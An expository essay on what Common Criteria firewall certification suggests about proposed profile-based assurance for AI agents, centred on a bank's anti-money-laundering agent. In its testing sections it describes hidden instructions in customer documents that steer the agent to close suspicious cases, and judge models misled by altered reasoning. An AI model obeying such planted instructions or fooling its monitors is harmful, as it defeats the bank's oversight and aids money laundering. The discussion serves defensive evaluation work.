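# What the Common Criteria record predicts for profile-based assurance of AI agents

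## How does a Common Criteria evaluation work?

The Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer hardware and software. A licensed laboratory checks a product against a written set of security requirements. A national body, called the scheme, then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate if it finds the work satisfactory. Typical products are firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Governments are the buyers who care most about the certificates, because they cannot inspect every product themselves. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former laboratory evaluator's study of how evaluations go wrong, reports that more than thirty countries belong to the arrangement for recognising one another's certificates, and that certification determines which products United States agencies may buy for national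 security systems.

Common Criteria evaluations have run since the late 1990s, so there is a long record of what this sort of assurance does well and badly. People now propose similar assessments for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as sending messages, changing files or moving money. An assessor would check the agent against an agent profile, a standard description of its domain, the actions it may take and the controls on it. How far the Common Criteria experience applies to agents depends on how the evaluations work.

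### Origins

The American government began evaluating commercial products because it wanted multi-user computers that could hold classified information without leaking it to users who lacked clearance. In August 1983 the Department of Defense's computer security centre, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, better known as the Orange Book. Its classes ran from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1 (verified design). Each class combined a set of required security features with a required depth of examination. Government teams did the evaluations, and only American vendors could apply.

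France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom developed their own criteria, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which the European Commission published in 1991. Canada followed in early 1993 with a blend of the American and European approaches. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts that vendors selling on both sides of the Atlantic then had to take one product through two evaluations. In June 1993 the seven organisations behind the various criteria agreed to merge them. They finished version 1.0 in January 1996, tried it on some real evaluations, revised it heavily and completed version 2.0 in April 1998, according to *Common Criteria* (1998), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The International Organization for Standardization adopted the result in 1999 as ISO/IEC 15408. The merged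 standard kept ITSEC's main departure from the Orange Book, which was to separate what a product does from how thoroughly somebody has checked it.

### Targets, profiles and requirements

Under the Common Criteria, laboratories evaluate a target of evaluation, which is the part of a product, in a named version and configuration, that lies inside a stated boundary. Part 1 of the current standard, Common Criteria (2022), allows the target to be a whole product, a piece of one, or several products together. The only condition is that nobody may present the evaluation of a piece as an evaluation of the whole.

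The security target is the vendor's statement of what it claims for one product, and the laboratory checks the product only against this document. Without a shared standard, two vendors could write very different security targets for similar firewalls, and buyers would struggle to compare the results. A protection profile addresses this by setting standard requirements for a whole category of products, and vendors write their security targets from it. User groups, vendors and government agencies have all written protection profiles.

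Both kinds of document contain functional requirements and assurance requirements. A functional requirement specifies what the product must do. The central one for firewalls is FFW_RUL_EXT.1, "stateful traffic filtering", which requires the firewall to track each connection that passes through it and drop packets that do not belong to a valid one. An assurance requirement specifies the evidence and testing that must support the vendor's claim. For example, ATE_IND.1, "independent testing – conformance", requires the laboratory to do its own testing of the product against its specification. A firewall could filter traffic perfectly and still fail its evaluation because the vendor did not produce the documents that the assurance requirements call for.

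### One firewall, from boundary to certificate

For example, a company that makes a network firewall and wants to sell it to governments needs a certificate. A firewall sits between an organisation's internal network and the internet and controls which traffic may pass. The latest requirements for firewalls are in a firewall module by the Network international Technical Community, ND-iTC (2026), whose members come from industry, government, testing laboratories and universities. Vendors use the module in addition to a general profile for network devices.

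The module starts from threats. In one, an outsider "maps" the internal network by learning which machines are on it and which services they offer, then attacks those services. For each threat, the module lists the functional requirements that counter it. For mapping, these are mainly the filtering requirements. A reader who disagrees with a profile can therefore usually find the exact line in dispute.

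The company's first important decision is where to draw the boundary of the evaluation. Suppose its firewall also filters traffic by application, blocking one messaging program and allowing another, and the company advertises this feature most prominently. The module does not cover application filtering. ND-iTC states explicitly that evaluators do not assess functions outside the chosen set of profiles and modules, so the firewall can be certified without any evaluation of that feature.

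Everything outside the boundary belongs to the operational environment, which the laboratory assumes works properly. A vendor can therefore leave some functions out of the evaluation. If the security target leaves checking users' identities to the customer's central directory, for instance, the laboratory assumes that the check works, and nobody tests it. Patel thinks each such delegation may be reasonable but enough of them together leave the evaluation with little substance. But a vendor that draws the boundary too widely must give the laboratory design evidence for components it did not make, such as another supplier's library, and the evaluation stalls if no one can produce that evidence.

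Once the boundary is settled, the company writes its security target and prepares the supporting evidence: descriptions of the product's interfaces, records that link the version number to a specific firmware file, and guides for administrators. The company pays for this work, whether its own staff or a consultant does it.

Next the company chooses and pays a laboratory that the scheme has licensed. In the standard, the sponsor is whoever requests and supports an evaluation, normally the vendor. Profiles are evaluated too, with the same roles. FMV's *PP-Configuration for Network Device and SSL/TLS Inspection Proxy (STIP)*, the Swedish scheme's public record for an earlier version of the firewall requirements, lists F5, a maker of network equipment, as the sponsor and atsec as the laboratory. The certificate is dated 16 April 2024.

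The laboratory first reviews the documents to check that the security target is complete and consistent and that it matches the profile it claims. The firewall module requires exact conformance, which means that a security target must contain everything its protection profile requires and may add only what the profile permits. A missing feature is therefore very hard to get around. Patel gives the example of an appliance with no local storage for audit records, evaluated against a profile that requires the device to store them locally. The company has to change the product, renegotiate what it claims or give up, because redrafting the documents does not help.

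An evaluator then unpacks the firewall and follows the vendor's setup guide to put the device in its evaluated configuration, the exact state to which the certificate will apply. This also tests the guide, because if a professional evaluator cannot reach that configuration with it, a busy network administrator will not either.

The laboratory's testing is close to scripted, because a companion document by ND-iTC sets out evaluation activities that are mandatory for firewalls claiming the module. To test a filtering rule, evaluators load it, send traffic that it allows and traffic that it forbids, and check what gets through. Much of the effort goes into the firewall's encrypted connections. Patel, who did this work at an American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, describes evaluators comparing the encryption options that a device actually negotiates with those in its security target, which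 may list twelve when the device offers nine. Evaluators also build deliberately broken chains of digital certificates to test whether the device rejects them, and for the right reason.

Every verdict needs a record detailed enough for a sceptical reviewer to reconstruct what happened. In practice, this means packet captures and screenshots tied to one test and one build. Some results are hard to document this way. When a device refuses a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the capture shows an encrypted exchange and then a closed connection. It does not show why the device refused, so the strength of the evidence depends partly on the evaluator's notes.

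The laboratory also searches for vulnerabilities. Firewalls evaluated under the network-device profile need only the lightest search in the standard, a survey of publicly known weaknesses with some penetration testing. Other products need a much more thorough search, up to a methodical analysis based on design documents and source code. If any of this work shows that a claim is false, the laboratory stops testing the affected requirement while the vendor repairs the product or amends the security target. An amended security target must be reviewed again.

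When the laboratory finishes, it writes an evaluation technical report and sends it to the scheme. In the United States, the scheme is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which NIST and the NSA set up together. The scheme's reviewers check whether the laboratory did its job properly, mostly by reading the record of its work, while the firewall stays at the laboratory. Americans call this step validation and most other countries call it certification, but NIST describes them as the same process. If the reviewers are satisfied, the scheme issues the certificate and adds the firewall to a public list. It also publishes the security target and a certification report, but the evaluation technical report, which holds the detailed evidence, stays private.

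The company whose product is being evaluated pays the laboratory. The agency that will rely on the certificate has no contract with the laboratory and no say in choosing it. National schemes differ in whether they charge for their part.

### The seven assurance levels

The standard supplies ready-made packages of assurance requirements so that nobody has to write a new list for every product. These packages are the evaluation assurance levels (EALs), which run from 1 to 7. Part 5 of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), defines them as follows.

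| Level | Name | Main addition at this level | Attacker the product should resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Laboratory tests against a specification; search for publicly known weaknesses | Not stated |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Developer's design information and test results; vulnerability analysis | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage; controls on the development environment | Basic |
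| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | More design detail; source code or its equivalent | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design descriptions; modular structure | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Formal model of selected security policies; layered, simple design | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal design analysis; laboratory confirmation of all the developer's tests | High |

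The last column measures effort. It combines the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation with features of the weakness, such as how long it can be exploited.

The levels also differ in what they require of the vendor. A laboratory can carry out an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help. According to the Common Criteria, EAL4 is the highest level at which a vendor is likely to find it economical to retrofit an existing product line. Above EAL4, the vendor more or less has to design for the level from the start. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow function. A vendor may also add individual requirements from higher levels, which the standard calls augmentation, unless its security target claims exact conformance to a profile.

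A higher evaluation assurance level (EAL) means that evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, not that it does more or is safer. A firewall with one modest security function evaluated at EAL4 has a higher grade than a firewall with twenty functions evaluated at EAL2, but a buyer cannot tell from the grades alone which would better protect a particular network. The American scheme has since dropped the levels in favour of exact conformance to profiles.

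### What a certificate means

A certificate covers only one version of a product in one configuration. An accredited laboratory evaluates it against the requirements in its security target, using the common evaluation method, and the scheme reviews that work before issuing the certificate. A pass means the evaluation satisfied every assurance requirement in the security target, which gives the stated degree of confidence that the product meets its functional requirements.

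An agency that buys the certified firewall and switches on application filtering is using a feature the certificate does not cover. The certificate also stops applying to the device if an administrator skips a page of the setup guide or installs the next firmware release, even if the new firmware is an improvement. The certificate records what a laboratory found with a given amount of effort on a particular date, which does not show that the firewall has no vulnerabilities.

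An evaluation also relies on assumptions about how and where the product will be used. Examples in the Common Criteria include that users will not write down their passwords and that the product will never be connected to an untrusted network. Evaluators take such assumptions as true, and under the standard "they are not tested in any way". Evaluators can object to an assumption that is plainly unrealistic for the type of product, but each customer is responsible for checking that its own building, staff and network meet the assumptions.

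Under the standard, the buyer should check that the security problem in the security target resembles its own, that its environment meets the stated conditions, and that its staff follow the guidance when they install and run the product. If any of these fails, the buyer cannot rely on the assurance. These checks are easy to skip because the public lists of certified products often give the name of the commercial product, while the extent of the evaluation appears only in the security target.

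A certificate also becomes less reliable over time. According to the standard, people will probably discover new vulnerabilities once a product is in use. The standard allows the developer either to correct the product or to rewrite the security target so that the new weakness falls outside the scope of the evaluation. Either change may invalidate the old results, and maintaining the assurance requires another evaluation.

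The introduction to the standard warns that an evaluation "has meaning only in the context" of the properties and methods involved, and advises purchasers to consider that context carefully. This advice is hard to follow in practice because the word "certified" leaves out the context, which is set out in a long technical document.

### Carrying the record over to agents

Six outcomes of the Common Criteria bear on the proposals for agents: the quality of the profiles, the cost and delay of evaluations, the effects of letting vendors choose their laboratory, what happened to the assurance levels, how mutual recognition between countries developed, and the security of certified products in use. Each outcome can be expected to recur under the new scheme only if its cause is also present there, however similar the paperwork is.

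Past Common Criteria outcomes help predict how an agent scheme will perform only if we know what caused them. If some laboratories were lenient because vendors paid them, we need to find out who picks the assessor in an agent scheme and who pays. If they were lenient because the requirements were so vague that an honest evaluator could pass almost anything, the payment arrangements matter less and the wording of the agent profile matters more. The record can only reveal causes that were present under Common Criteria, and agents may fail in ways that firewalls never did.

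## What would profile-based assurance of AI agents look like?

The most detailed proposal so far comes from finance. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that a bank describe each of its agents in a standard document, the Agent Reliability Profile, and then test the agent against that description. Michael Hsu, the lead author, is a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises America's national banks. Three of the six authors belong to MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that began with speed tests for AI hardware. Hsu co-chairs its financial services working group, which includes several banks, according to MLCommons' letter to the Financial Stability Board, *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026).

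The paper is a working draft from September 2026, and its authors have asked for comments. They discuss pilots only as future work, and no bank or vendor appears to have reported one by early December 2026.

Financial firms already use agents heavily. Hsu and colleagues cite BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents, and the payments company Stripe, which each week merges more than 1,300 code changes written by agents and reviewed by humans. Each firm has its own way of recording what its agents may do, so outsiders struggle to compare them.

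American bank supervisors have not filled this gap. In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of relying on quantitative models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Hsu and colleagues think this left supervisors' expectations undefined. The exclusion may matter less than they suggest, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. The agencies also promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. For now, the Profile (the authors' short name for their document) has no equivalent of the American procurement rule that makes vendors seek Common Criteria certificates.

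### The claim about one agent

The draft's worked example is an agent that helps a bank look for money laundering. Monitoring software raises an alert when a customer's transactions look suspicious. The agent reads the alert, pulls the transaction history, compares it with the bank's guidance, and drafts an explanation and a recommendation. A human analyst then decides what to do with the case.

Hsu and colleagues write the scope of the bank's claim as

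S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where D is the deployment, T its autonomy tier, O its operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ the sets of permitted and prohibited actions, and C the control envelope. The bank claims that the agent works reliably within these limits, and claims nothing about its behaviour outside them.

**The deployment (D)** is the agent as the bank runs it: the model and its version, the surrounding software, the tools, the credentials, the settings and the environment. Two copies of the same commercial product count as separate deployments if one runs in a test environment with read-only access and the other has credentials for live systems.

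**The autonomy tier (T)** depends on how much the agent does alone and who takes over when it cannot continue. At T0 the system only reads or suggests. At T1 a person triggers each action. At T2 the agent carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action. At T3 it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4 it acts without real-time approval, software blocks anything outside its limits, and the system must fall back to a tested safe state if something goes wrong. The draft's example of T4 is software that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds. An agent with unspecified limits is marked U, for unprofiled. The bank must then fix the problem, formally accept it as a high risk, or suspend the agent.

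The anti-money-laundering agent is at T2 because an analyst approves every outcome. But an approval button is not enough to establish this. If the logs show analysts accepting recommendations by reflex, the agent counts as T3 whatever its settings require. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking how long approvals take and how often analysts edit or reject a recommendation. A bank can also insert harmless wrong recommendations and count how many the analysts catch. Common Criteria evaluators would usually treat the analysts' diligence as an assumption about the environment and leave it untested.

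**The operational design domain (O)** is a term from automated driving, where it means the conditions in which a car may drive itself. Here it covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure. The draft lists fifty-two candidate use cases, including mortgage origination, insurance claims, software development, fraud-alert triage in retail banking and triage of money-laundering alerts. The example agent's domain is narrower, covering only retail customers and two suspicious patterns: structuring (splitting up transactions to stay below a reporting threshold) and the rapid movement of funds. It excludes sanctions evasion and terrorist financing. The agent should notice when an alert falls outside its domain and stop, refuse or escalate, an ability the draft calls boundary detection.

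**The action sets (A⁺ and A⁻)** draw on twelve classes of action, ranging roughly from those with no side effects to those that expand what the agent can do.

| Class | Example | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Query transactions | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Score a transaction | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo | Fully |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest an outcome for an alert | Fully |
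| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Yes |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Close a case | Partly |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it amplifies risk |
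| A12 Delegate | Create a sub-agent | Amplifies what the agent can do |

The anti-money-laundering agent's permitted list, A⁺, covers action classes A1 to A4. Its prohibited list, A⁻, includes closing a case, notifying a customer, freezing an account and filing with a regulator. Adding a case note is on neither list, but it is effectively prohibited, because under the draft's rules the claim fails if the agent's permissions reach any class outside A⁺. A⁻ still seems useful, because testers can use it to choose which actions to try to provoke.

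**The control envelope (C)** is everything that contains the agent. The draft's catalogue has fifty-five controls in six layers: the model, its tools, the surrounding software, the environment, communication between agents, and the platform that manages them. Examples are credentials with minimal privileges, caps on transactions, a tested kill switch and limits on network access. The money-laundering agent's three main controls are analyst approval, read-only access to customer data and a record of the evidence behind each recommendation. Hsu and colleagues leave the choice of controls to the institution and its regulators. The Profile describes the chosen controls, and testing shows whether they exist.

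### From a claim to a Profile

The issued document adds four things to the claim:

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E is the evidence, and it records whether each entry came from a measurement, a configuration file, a signed document or somebody's word. F is the set of floors. V states how long the Profile lasts (at most one month for the money-laundering agent) and which changes void it. I identifies the issuer, the subject and the method, and contains the signatures.

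A floor is a condition that the agent must pass however well it performs on average. The example agent has four. It must not attempt a prohibited outcome, filing or customer contact. It must not invent facts in a narrative. It must detect the edge of its domain with reliability above a mandatory threshold, and it must handle customer data correctly. An agent that tries to file a report fails the first floor even if its credentials block the attempt. The draft gives no number for the boundary detection threshold.

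There are three levels of assurance, and the form of the Profile stays the same at each.

At Level 1, the Asserted Profile, a tool called the Profile Builder reads the bank's policies and system settings, fills in the fields and flags contradictions, without anyone running the agent. If the bank's policy allows the anti-money-laundering agent only to read customer data but its credential also allows it to write, the Profile records the conflict. A named owner reviews the result and signs it.

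At Level 2, the Validated Profile, the bank tests the agent in its own environment with a second tool, the Profile Validator. The scenarios include routine work, cases outside the agent's domain, tool failures, hostile inputs and attempts to induce prohibited actions. For the anti-money-laundering agent, testers might submit an alert about sanctions evasion, or a document with hidden instructions to close the case. Hsu and colleagues expect this stage to reveal controls that are documented but not implemented, and permissions broader than the bank's policy allows.

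At Level 3, the Verified Profile, a qualified independent assessor runs the same Validator and signs the result. The draft leaves open what qualifies an assessor and how to handle conflicts of interest. A bank may reach different levels for different parts of the claim, and the lowest becomes the headline level.

Separately, a Profile can carry a benchmark flag, which requires an independent assessor to run the agent in a shared reference environment on hidden scenarios that change over time. Unlike results from a bank's own environment, these results can be compared between institutions. The flag does not raise the assurance level, because the reference environment differs from the bank's live systems. Benchmarking is expected to cost the most.

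### How it maps onto the Common Criteria

| Common Criteria | Agent Reliability Profile | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Target of evaluation | The deployment | Close, though it also takes in the operating environment |
| Security target | The claim S(D) and its out-of-scope statement | Close |
| Protection profile | No required minimum for a use case | Missing |
| Functional requirements | Action limits, controls and floors | Partial, since the institution chooses the limits and controls |
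| Assurance requirements | The evidence needed at each level | Close |
| Common evaluation method | The Validator and its test plan | Partial |
| Evaluation assurance levels | Levels 1 to 3 | Loose |
| Licensed laboratory | Independent assessor, at Level 3 and for the benchmark | Partial |
| Scheme | None, though the authors raise the idea of a registry | Missing |
| Certificate | The Profile, which the agent's owner issues | Weak |
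| Evaluation technical report | The Profile Package, a file of supporting evidence | Close |
| Maintenance of a certificate | The list of changes that void a Profile | Close |
| Recognition Arrangement | None | Missing |

Level 2 and Level 3 tests improve on the old model because they run with the bank's actual credentials, data and controls, whereas a firewall laboratory accepts the customer's environment without testing it. However, the result applies to only one deployment. One firewall certificate serves every buyer who uses the certified configuration, but two banks running the same vendor's agent need two Profiles. A vendor's own assessment can go into the file as evidence but cannot replace either Profile.

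The evaluation assurance levels only partly fit as the precedent Hsu and colleagues cite for backing the same kind of claim with evidence of increasing rigour and independence. An outside laboratory tests the product even at EAL1, so an EAL1 certificate already has the independence that the draft reserves for Level 3, its top level. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 of the draft changes only who tests the agent, not how thoroughly it is tested.

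As with firewalls, a higher level does not mean that an agent has tighter controls. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival rating system for agents, cites the Common Criteria levels as a precedent for keeping a rating separate from the strength of the evidence for it.

The biggest difference between the two kinds of profile is that a protection profile exists before any vendor comes forward, whereas the Agent Reliability Profile describes one deployment after its owner has decided how to run it. The Agent Reliability Profile is therefore much more like a security target. A second bank that lets its anti-money-laundering agent close cases without an analyst could in principle reach Level 3, as the first bank did, if it describes the arrangement accurately and the agent passes the floors the bank has set.

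According to the draft, anyone reading the two documents would see the difference, since one lists T2 and the other T4. That is an advantage over two security targets that share no profile, but it depends on people reading more than the level.

### What could serve as a protection profile?

The benchmark comes closest, because its organisers would fix the floors along with the environment, the tools, the data and the scoring method, so every agent benchmarked for alert triage would face the same minimum. It is also the furthest from existing. The last of the five phases in the draft's programme is a first benchmark environment for a single use case, and according to the draft, researchers still have to work out exactly what the system under test should include.

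The catalogue of controls offers another starting point. Hsu and colleagues observe that in practice controls tend to fall into a few standard sets for each layer. A set for the tool layer might combine minimal credentials, transaction caps and a list of allowed actions. The draft does not define these sets, and they would work as protection profiles only if somebody stated which use cases need which set.

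The draft includes a Platform Baseline Profile for agents built on in-house platforms, which large banks increasingly use. The platform's owner claims that no agent on it can exceed a stated autonomy tier, take actions outside a stated set or access data it isn't authorized to see. Each agent's own Profile incorporates those guarantees by reference. This imposes common requirements on many agents, but the platform's owner writes them and they apply to only one platform. They also cover only containment, so an agent could meet them all and still give poor recommendations.

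An older MLCommons project, the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder (MLCommons, 2025), is a prototype that sets a common standard for products. It assesses a product on a specific task against a sequence of principles, such as staying within set boundaries. The product moves up by meeting reliability thresholds for each principle in turn. Because the thresholds are shared, the ladder works more like a protection profile than the Agent Reliability Profile does. Its weakness is that it grades the product, but most of what makes the money-laundering agent safe or dangerous is in the bank's settings.

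*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates the domain from the deployment more cleanly. It describes a "Domain Governance Profile" that defines what requirements mean in a field such as trading but gives no agent permission to act. A separate policy and an upper limit set by the responsible person determine what an agent may do. Shajari has tested the design only in simulated trading.

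A true protection profile for alert triage would not be hard to write in the draft's own vocabulary. It might allow no tier above T2 and no actions beyond A4, require analyst approval, read-only credentials and Level 3, and give numbers for the floors. Finding someone with the authority to impose it is harder. The draft allows for a regulator or standards body to require a particular level, and each bank's own governance already decides which tiers and actions are acceptable. In its letter to the Financial Stability Board, MLCommons asked for shared conventions for describing agents and for standard evaluations, but not for minimum controls. This may be a sensible first step, since nobody can set a minimum in terms that two banks understand differently. But without minimum controls, the part of the Common Criteria that made products in a category comparable is still missing.

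### Other designs

Three other efforts divide the work differently.

*AI Assurance Levels.* *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The audits would cover the whole company, including AI systems it uses only internally, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety. Independent auditors would check the company's claims and judge its practices against its stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The requirements would therefore come from several sources, and auditors could add their own criteria.

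The four levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, grade how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and make fewer assumptions. At AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. This is closer to the evaluation assurance levels than the draft that cites them is, because the auditor is independent throughout and the depth of examination increases. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. The paper, a proposal from January 2026, also calls for a body to oversee the auditors. This body would have the role that the scheme has under the Common Criteria, which the Agent Reliability Profile assigns to no one.

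*AIUC-1.* The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that offers both standards and insurance for agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The company writes the requirements, and outside auditors assess a vendor's agent and the vendor's controls around it. Unlike the other designs here, AIUC-1 is already a commercial certification. Like a protection profile, it applies one set of requirements to many vendors' products, but it covers agents in general, so it cannot be as specific about money-laundering alerts as a firewall module is about network traffic.

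According to its February programme page, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) has three parts: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent identity and security evaluations. It has no fixed unit of assessment and appoints no assessor.

NIST has continued its work on agents since then. In October it joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents under training or evaluation act outside their instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) also gives the current name of NIST's AI centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed later that month,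 as the second post in a NIST series on how to identify agents and establish what they have authority to do. In November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, with comments open until 18 December. Future agent profiles could use this material much as the firewall module used a list of threats, but somebody would still have to turn it into requirements that an agent can pass or fail.

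## Can an agent be tested against written requirements as a firewall can?

Laboratories can test the software controls around an agent much as they test a firewall, but they cannot test the agent's judgment that way because nobody can write down everything the agent might do. How much the Common Criteria record predicts for an agent requirement depends on whether the requirement covers the controls or the judgment.

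### Testing from a list

Common Criteria testing works best when a claim covers a list of cases that an evaluator can test one by one. If a firewall's security target lists twelve encryption options, known as cipher suites, the evaluator can test the claim fully by attempting twelve connections, one with each suite. The same approach works for a claim that the firewall rejects outdated protocol versions, because there are only a few of them.

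The evaluator needs to test each entry only once because the firewall will behave the same way until someone changes its configuration. The evaluator also knows the correct result in advance.

According to Patel, false entries on these lists are rarely deliberate. Vendors copy the security target from an earlier product, write it from a specification sheet, or supply a setup guide that switches off a feature they claim the product has. A bank could make any of these mistakes when it describes an agent's permissions, and a tester could catch them in the same way.

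Even a firewall can receive far more kinds of packet than anyone could send in a test. Testers therefore sort inputs into classes that the device should treat alike and try one or two from each. For example, they might send one packet that a rule allows and one that it forbids. This method, called equivalence partitioning, is reasonable when a programmer has written a rule that handles the whole class in the same way.

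### When behaviour is learned

A language model's behaviour comes from training, and no written rule guarantees that it will treat two similar cases alike. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes how to reassign military units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester using equivalence partitioning would group both under "unit reassignment" and might test only the harmless one.

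Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents.

| What testers assume | What an agent does to the assumption |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes that testers can specify | It works out its actions as it goes, and the route matters as well as the result |
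| Testers can specify the inputs | It chooses its own sources, and text it retrieves can work as an instruction |
| The connected tools and systems stay fixed | It may gain tools or sub-agents after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow |
| Evidence stays current until someone declares a change | Its memory can alter its behaviour while the version number stays the same |
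| The objective stays fixed | It may reorder its priorities as circumstances change |
| Parts behave together much as they did alone | Agents pass one another free text that no specification covers |
| A human supervisor can step in | It may act too fast, or too opaquely, for the supervisor to follow |

Richard and colleagues reached these findings by reasoning about documents, with a dozen interviews as background. They ran no experiments, and classified programmes may already deal with some of the problems. The assumptions also fail to different degrees in different agents. The money-laundering agent in the draft by Hsu and colleagues handles two suspicious patterns and cannot act on its own recommendations. If the bank also gave it a fixed set of tools, wiped its memory after each alert and ran it without sub-agents, several rows of the table would largely stop applying. The first and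 fourth rows would still apply, because a model would still be writing the recommendations.

Patel sees a similar difficulty from the laboratory's side. It is unclear what functional requirements to set for a learned component, or what tests to prescribe for them. A firewall profile can start from known threats, but the typical failures of learned components are found only by accident or by looking for them. Once known, a failure can be added to the list of things to test, as hidden instructions in documents already have been, but a profile written today cannot include failures that nobody has found yet.

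### What a clean record is worth

If testers cannot try every case, they can try a sample and estimate how often the agent fails. Suppose its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three.

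Three hundred clean runs support a claim that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, and 30,000 support a claim of less than 1 in 10,000. Short trials show very little. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when operators should let agents act unattended, calculates that ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 25.9%, though the true rate may well be much lower.

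A low failure rate per action can still mean many failures. At a rate of 0.5%, which takes about 600 failure-free runs to support, the same paper's figures for 1,000 unattended actions are five expected failures and a 99.3% chance of at least one.

The number of runs needed also rises with each failure. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates this for a learned controller in a simulated environment, with a target failure rate of 5% and 90% confidence. With no failures, 45 runs are enough. One failure raises the requirement to 77, and two raise it to 105. A tester who repairs the agent after a failure has to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

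Thirty thousand runs may be practical. If each takes ten minutes, a hundred copies of the agent could finish in about two days, which no laboratory could do with a hundred physical firewalls. Checking the results is harder. A person who spent five minutes on each would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

The calculation also rests on assumptions that are easy to break:

- **The runs are independent.** Suppose a bank tests 30 alerts ten times each. If the alert largely determines whether the agent fails, the bank has something closer to 30 independent runs than 300, and the bound is nearer 10% than 1%.
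- **The failure rate stays the same.** An agent that remembers earlier cases may behave differently in run 300 from how it behaved in run 1.
- **The test cases resemble real use.** A clean record on routine alerts says little about a customer type that the sample left out.
- **Somebody recognises every failure.** Testers often use another model as the judge, but Richard and colleagues cite work in which rewording the judge's instructions changed its verdicts. In other work they cite, altering an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

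An adversary breaks the third assumption on purpose. Suppose that one wording in 100,000, if hidden in a customer's document, makes the agent recommend closing a suspicious case. A random sample of 30,000 wordings would miss it about three times in four, and the tester would report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. A money launderer who finds the wording can use it every time, so the failure rate that matters to the bank is close to 100%.

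Testers can and should search for such wordings too, but an unsuccessful search doesn't give a 3/n bound, because what it shows depends on the searchers' skill and how long they tried. Vulnerability analysis in firewall evaluations has the same weakness. Patel points out that the evaluation method can prescribe a process of searching and testing, but not a step that reliably finds an unknown flaw.

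Human review introduces a further mismatch. Under the policy in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, an agent may act alone after completing enough human-approved runs. Those runs measure how often the agent fails under review, but the operator then removes the reviewer. A year of good outcomes with an analyst approving every case would not establish how the money-laundering agent would perform without one.

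### Refusals are harder to test than successes

Most security requirements specify what must not happen. According to Patel, evaluators spend most of the day trying to provoke failures, using tests such as sending oversized packets, entering wrong passwords, and trying settings that the device should reject. Testing that a device refuses something involves three conditions that are usually met without extra work when testing that it does something. The evaluator must be able to cause the forbidden situation, the device must refuse for the right reason, and the record must show that it refused for that reason.

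Testing against written requirements can be difficult even with a firewall. Some requirements concern internal faults, such as a failing source of random numbers, that testers cannot trigger from outside the device. The vendor then supplies a special test build, so the laboratory tests something slightly different from what customers buy. The device may also reject a broken certificate for the wrong reason, and the record of an encrypted connection may not show the reason.

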